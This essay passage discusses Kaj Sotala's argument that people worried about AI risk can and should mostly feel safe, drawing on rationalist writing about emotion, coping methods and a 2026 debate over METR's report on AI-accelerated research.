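In an aside, Sotala says that constantly feeling unsafe without a matching risk of attack probably warrants "a diagnosis of an anxiety disorder". The obvious candidate is generalised anxiety disorder, but a diagnosis under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires considerably more than that feeling.

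The person must have excessive anxiety and worry about several things on more days than not for at least six months, and must find the worry hard to control. Adults must also have at least three of six symptoms: restlessness, tiredness, trouble concentrating, irritability, tense muscles and poor sleep. These problems must cause significant distress or interfere with the person's life, and the diagnosis applies only if no drug, medical condition or other mental disorder explains them better.

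Somebody who feels vaguely unsafe all day but sleeps well and enjoys their work wouldn't meet the criteria. Somebody who worried only about AI, however intensely, probably wouldn't either, because the criteria require worry about several things. Many people who always feel unsafe may well meet them, but a clinician would have to ask about much more than how likely they think harm is.

*The evolution of personality disorders* points out that clinicians and evolutionary theorists mean different things by "excessive." A false alarm can be normal in Nesse's sense and still make someone miserable enough to need help.

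### Why a good argument may not calm anyone

Accepting Sotala's arguments is more likely to relieve a reader's fear if the fear came from the reader's beliefs. Sotala suspects that some rationalists became anxious first and found reasons for it later.

In studies that followed people over time, Lopez and colleagues found that symptoms of depression and anxiety predicted later worry and brooding (a partial correlation of 0.17) somewhat better than worry and brooding predicted later symptoms (0.11), after adjusting for how people were doing at the start. The influence seems to run both ways, but slightly more strongly from feelings to thoughts. The studies didn't test beliefs about AI and can't rule out other causes, but they give Sotala's guess a little support. They also suggest that disproving a frightening thought may leave much of the fear in place.

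Therapists often treat phobias by exposing people to what they fear. Nesse notes that brief exposures don't work, but that exposures lasting many minutes to hours reliably cure simple phobias. Someone who spends an afternoon near a harmless snake can see that nothing happens. People who fear AI have no such test, because they learn very little about the next ten years from another day without a disaster.

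The reader who compared a frightened person to a soldier hearing an unfamiliar voice on the radio also explained why the soldier might not obey an order to stand down. The order is unauthenticated, but it could still be genuine, since the commanding officer's radio may have died. But a soldier who stands down on an enemy's order could be captured, or court-martialled for disobeying his real orders, so he needs good grounds for believing the voice. If standing down also seems tactically senseless, he might refuse until the officer arrives in person.

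The comparison resembles Nesse's principle, because in both cases relaxing too soon could be disastrous. It also explains why a good argument may not be enough to reassure someone. "Your fear isn't helping you" is good advice if true, but an enemy would say it too, so a frightened person has to decide whether to trust the speaker before the reasoning can do much good. The reader thanked Sotala for an essay that didn't feel like an attempt "to make me more vulnerable to something bad", and thought it might have shifted the feeling a bit.

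## Whether feelings should fit the facts or serve a purpose

Some readers of *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time* liked its advice but objected to its "should". One of them thought that how people feel about a risk matters less than how they plan for it. On this view, the threat imminence continuum helps people think better, and steadier feelings follow. Sotala asked whether the reader believed that thoughts come first and feelings second. He thinks a person's emotional state strongly affects which thoughts they can have. The reader agreed that thoughts and feelings affect each other, but held that deliberate changes usually start with thoughts. Sotala accepted this, and he had already conceded that writing the essay would have been pointless if ideas didn't affect feelings.

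Another reader objected that people can't control their emotions, so it makes no sense to say they "should" feel something or to call a feeling "rational". Sotala replied that he doesn't assume people have such control, and he suspects that trying to control emotions often does harm. He calls a feeling epistemically rational if its implied beliefs are correct, and instrumentally rational if it helps bring about what the person cares about. A feeling can meet or fail either standard whether or not anyone can change it. People can also influence their feelings indirectly, for instance by playing music or by telling themselves that they are wrong to feel safe. The reader's objection would also apply to the claim that people should never feel safe.

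A third reader defended "should" with examples. They didn't want to feel sudden homicidal anger or fear of leaving their own room, and would do their best to get rid of such feelings. Someone replied that thinking "I shouldn't feel this" is what keeps people stuck. In exposure therapy for a fear of dogs, for example, the patient has to stop fighting the fear and find out whether the dog is dangerous, which they never do if they decide beforehand that the fear is wrong.

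An anxious reader could take Sotala's title as one more rule they are breaking, and become ashamed of their fear.

### Fear and grief

The two kinds of rationality can conflict. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a LessWrong post, describes someone who is sad because they think an AI catastrophe is likely. If they are right, their sadness rests on a true belief, but it may make them worse at reducing the danger, and it tempts them to talk themselves into a lower estimate of the risk. Sotala's distinction describes this conflict well but doesn't settle which standard should take priority.

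Sotala can mostly avoid this question because he writes about fear. On his account, fear implies that a threat is close and that running or fighting would help, so fear of AI is both mistaken and useless. Sadness implies only that something valuable will probably be lost. His argument about readiness levels doesn't show that sadness is mistaken, and a person could follow all his advice about alarm and still grieve for much of the day.

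Avoiding the grief could also backfire. One reply to the post pointed out that people who avoid sadness by not thinking about how high the risk is may end up working on things that don't reduce it.

### The hot iron and the grim-o-meter

Yudkowsky defended the first standard in *Feeling Rational* (2007), long before Sotala's essay. He rejects the popular idea that rational people have no emotions, and calls an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on ways of thinking that produce mistakes. Fear is wrong if you mistakenly believe that an iron approaching your face is hot, and calm is wrong if you mistakenly believe it is cool. If he dreamed that his dead brother was alive, he would be happy in the dream and sad on waking, but only the happiness would depend on something false. He holds calm to the same test as any other emotion because he does not regard it as "a privileged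 default".

That last point seems to favour the never-safe claim, because if AI is like the hot iron, calm people are wrong. But another of Yudkowsky's examples counts against the claim. Most people who believed that a goblin in their closet had tied their shoelaces together would be angry. A very calm person might not be, but would still expect to find the laces tied. So someone can lack an emotion without having a false belief. Two people could both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, one frightened and the other calm, without either being wrong about the world.

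The LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion* has a stricter maxim: "seek to feel fully that emotion which fits the facts". This assumes that only one emotion fits the facts, and it can be hard on people. One person recalled thinking, after their mother died, that it was an error not to feel in their gut how much her death had destroyed. They later decided that knowing this was different from feeling it, and that forcing the feeling would do no good.

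*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* rejects the standard that feelings should fit the facts. It argues that beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate, but no theorem of probability implies that people should be sad when their prospects get worse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the same objection, pointing out that if you turn the wrong knob on a tap, expecting cold water, nobody would call the hot water irrational. One reply to the post suggested that the dispute is only about a word. That seems partly right, since everyone involved would want the person with the iron to find out how hot it is. The word matters more when someone knows the facts and wonders whether it is still all right to feel calm.

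Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, starts from what feelings are for. He thinks many people carry a "grim-o-meter", an internal gauge that they feel obliged to match to how bad the world is. They get a bit grimmer when they might fail a class, and grimmer again when they hear of an earthquake, and may feel guilty if the mood doesn't last. Soares compares them to a film detective on a kidnapping case who clenches his jaw tighter as the danger to the child grows and relaxes only after the rescue.

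Soares says a gauge like this has perhaps seven settings, or twelve at most, which is too few to represent billions of lives. If it tracked the whole world, it would stay at maximum. If people rescaled it to the normal ups and downs of human affairs, it would swing with events that have little to do with their day, such as economic shocks in China. He wants people to use it for local occasions, getting grimmer when their work gets harder and less grim when they can rest. Someone can face the bad things in the world, draw resolve from them and then enjoy a picnic.

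Twelve settings could cover everything from one death to the death of everyone alive if each setting stood for about eight times as many deaths as the one below, so the small number of settings is not a decisive objection. Soares's better argument is that such a gauge would be useless even if it were accurate, because it would give the same reading whether a person should work hard or rest that day.

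A colleague of Yudkowsky's once compared the two maxims and thought each was good advice for some people but risky for anyone who had never heard of the other. Sotala can use both because he gives feelings of safety a narrow meaning. If feeling safe implies only that no attacker is near, a person at home worrying about AI can feel safe and pass Yudkowsky's test, while keeping the feeling calibrated to their immediate circumstances, as Soares recommends. They would fail Yudkowsky's test if feeling safe implied that the future is secure. Malcolm Ocean evidently took the words "you're safe now" in this wider sense, and arguing that the feeling is useful would not have made them true.

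### What trust has to earn

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Sotala's point about the drawbacks of alertness in a larger argument in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). He describes an outlook he finds in Yudkowsky, which he calls "deep atheism". A deep atheist stops trusting God, and then also nature, parents, teachers, institutions and intelligence itself. Carlsmith quotes the line "You are not safe. Ever" as part of this outlook and asks what it could mean. If it means only that reality might turn out to be terrible, he doesn't think it shows that people must check everything for themselves.

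He cites Sotala's point that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify the burden of vigilance, and adds that this burden varies from person to person. He sometimes finds the constant watchfulness of Yudkowsky's fictional characters "grinding and relentless and tiring". Such vigilance may come easily to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky is probably unusual.

Carlsmith also argues that someone who follows the evidence can end up trusting, for example if they look into their parents and their civilisation and find both competent. When a parent says that something is safe, a child deciding whether to check should ask how likely they are to improve on the parent's answer, since the child may make even more mistakes than the parent does. This fills a gap in Sotala's account, because alertness prevents little harm if someone better informed is already watching for danger. The argument is less reassuring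 about AI, where the best-informed people disagree and some are very worried.

Carlsmith also doesn't think the evidence is generally reassuring. He lists death, disease, poverty and existential risk, and asks whether they look like safety. He wants evidence to determine how safe people feel, whereas Sotala also asks whether feeling unsafe would help. If a threat is probable but inescapable, Carlsmith's rule could justify a fear that Sotala's would not.

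Carlsmith does recognise that knowledge can do damage. Rationalists sometimes say that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. He replies that enduring a fact is different from enduring the knowledge of it, and that knowledge has broken some people. He doesn't think AI risk affects him much from day to day, but when he talks to people who aren't worried about it and starts to see the world as they do, he sometimes feels a background tension lift that he hadn't known was there. If others are like him, they may underestimate how much their worry affects them.

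### Sotala's four levels

In 2023 Sotala said that changing a feeling takes different tools from changing a belief, but he didn't describe those tools. He described them in August 2025, when he sorted the methods of coaches, therapists and spiritual teachers into four levels. His main example is someone who is single and longs for a partner, but he mentions existential risk at the start. He says that thinking about this risk may make people feel unsafe, and that people will probably do more to prevent it if they feel mostly safe.

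| Level | Sotala's question | A version for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | How do I solve this problem directly? | Donate, or find useful work on the problem |
| 2. Removing blockers | What's preventing me from pursuing solutions? | Examine the belief that nothing I do could matter |
| 3. Removing necessities | Do I really need this to be okay? | Stop requiring a saved world before I can rest |
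| 4. Accepting experience | Can I be okay with not being okay? | Notice the dread and a tight chest without fighting them |

When a problem is too big for one person to solve, acting on it means making some difference. A person can remove a necessity without denying that the problem is real. Sotala's example is global poverty, which is bad whether or not a given person is miserable about it. He denies only that the world's problems oblige anyone to be constantly unhappy. Ocean used to have a necessity of this kind, a rule against feeling safe until people had solved AI. Donating more money would hardly have removed it.

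The levels affect each other. Sotala thinks blockers often form to protect people from the pain of a necessity. A person who can't bear the thought of failing to prevent a catastrophe might avoid trying. Someone who can't tolerate the possibility that a problem is too hard to solve in their lifetime may convince themselves that a simplistic solution will work. In that case the feeling makes them less useful and their beliefs less accurate, so the two standards lead to the same recommendation.

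At the fourth level, accepting a feeling may make it fade, but only if the person isn't accepting it for that purpose. Sotala admits this is confusing. It is the same point as the one about the dog phobia, and it limits what a coach can promise.

Sotala supports the scheme with invented clients rather than trials, and he stands to gain from it, since his post ends with an advertisement for his coaching. He says he isn't qualified to help people with serious mental health problems. He doesn't call any level the best. He suggests trying methods, keeping those that work and moving to another level when they stop helping. One reader proposed adding a level zero for sleep, physical health and support from other people. Sotala liked the idea but wasn't sure it fitted his scale.

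### Staying sane

Yudkowsky's later advice is less about feelings than about what people do about them. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he explains how he copes with expecting the world to end, and predicts that almost nobody will be able to copy him. His first method is a writer's distaste for cliché. He sees going mad as doom approaches as an obvious plot, so he refuses to follow it. The second is remembering that the end of the world isn't about him. He describes someone who thought they were about to build AGI, talked to him, and then began agonising about how they had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because they had found a new way to make the story about themselves.

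His third method is to decide to stay sane. He compares this to a trick he uses for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up, sets that picture as his next action and lets it happen. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't deceiving himself about what he will do. In the same way, he refuses to make a plan in which he goes insane.

Sotala, who wanted emotions to fit the facts, now also chooses his behaviour for its usefulness, but he doesn't choose his beliefs that way. He doesn't claim to be able to choose every feeling. Touching a hot stove hurts no matter what a person expects, and he allows that some suffering may be just as direct.

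One reply, which a later commenter attributes to Sotala, was that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. People who found meaning in leaving a mark on the world may have no idea what a sane response would be if the world isn't going to survive. The answer to this was "Stay still, die quietly", unless they had a better plan. That advice meets the low standard of not making things worse, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to change careers or have a child.

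Another reader said they had no plans to go insane but were very anxious about everyone dying. They used to read *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, at bedtime and slept badly. Their girlfriend suggested that the book might be the cause, which hadn't occurred to them, and they slept well again after they stopped reading it. A level-one remedy fixed the part of the problem that could be fixed, and the problem was not a failure of character.

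*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) might have given reason to doubt the remedy if its use had spread from bedtime to the rest of the day. The guide's writer, a new parent who thinks catastrophe is very likely, compares the situation to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone has the illness. The writer accepts changing feelings by making beliefs truer or by changing reality, but rules out comforting falsehoods and distractions that leave people worse at dealing with the danger. The writer advises making room for unpleasant feelings alongside good meals, music and time with one's child. The writer expects to look at doom too much for their own good, and accepts this because most people look too little.

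Sotala's fourth level is similar, but feeling safe isn't the guide's goal. The guide shows that a person can reject constant alarm and still choose to keep the danger in mind, even though this leaves them somewhat worse off. That choice makes most sense for someone whose attention to the danger leads to useful work.

### The alarm of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as the company's historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI itself. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better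 AI, less than a year away. Many people moved their AI forecasts to earlier dates.

METR had warned that much of its evidence came from well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade automatically, and that it couldn't tell how far the progress carried over to messier ones. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at every cognitive task, would have to do the messy ones too. Sotala thought that half the AI safety blogs had dropped the warning and concluded that superintelligence was imminent. He wrote in *Kaj's shortform feed* on LessWrong that he felt "a bit crazy" watching this.

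METR also warned in its report that its benchmark scores might understate the real change, since improvement in the mathematics scores hadn't sped up much even as AI was resolving Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On the same page, Sotala recalls suggesting about ten years earlier that abstract mathematics might take AI particularly long to master, and he says that prediction has been falsified.

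Several readers shared his unease. One said checking LessWrong had lately raised their stress for the day without teaching them much, but they respected its users' judgement enough to wonder whether they were in denial. Another called the site alarmist and thought people were changing their forecasts because the evidence suited the mood. A third had stopped deferring to anyone on timelines because they thought one group of clever people was bound to be wrong.

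Defenders of the alarm answered that the METR report was only part of the case. A contributor to the AI Futures Project's forecast pointed to AI's progress in mathematics, and another forecaster in the thread gave that progress more weight than METR's figures. One defender said the talk of well-specified tasks "smells like copium", slang for comforting self-deception, and asked the sceptics to show that skill at messy tasks is a separate ability that has barely improved with recent progress.

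A sceptic replied that a doubling of speed signals an imminent takeoff only according to certain models of AI progress, and that because those models hadn't predicted the doubling, it was a reason to trust them less. The defender answered that an unexpected result counts against a model only if a rival model predicted it better. The sceptic had no rival model to offer and said that the result might simply leave everyone more uncertain. That is fair, but uncertainty about when AI will take off doesn't justify confidence that it will be late.

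Each side suspected that the other's feelings were determining its beliefs. Robin Hanson had raised this possibility in a comment on *Feeling Rational*, writing that strong emotions tend to go with bias. Fear could make a weak argument for short timelines look strong, and a wish for comfort could do the same for a weak argument against them.

Sotala's case for feeling safe doesn't depend on his doubts about the forecast. Someone in the thread, probably Sotala, also warned that doubting imminent superintelligence doesn't mean "we're safe", because people could misuse weaker AI or lose control of it. The reader who found LessWrong stressful was trying to work out which side was right before deciding how to feel about the site, but may not have needed to. An hour of reading that leaves someone tense and teaches them almost nothing is a bad use of time even if the alarming forecasts are correct.
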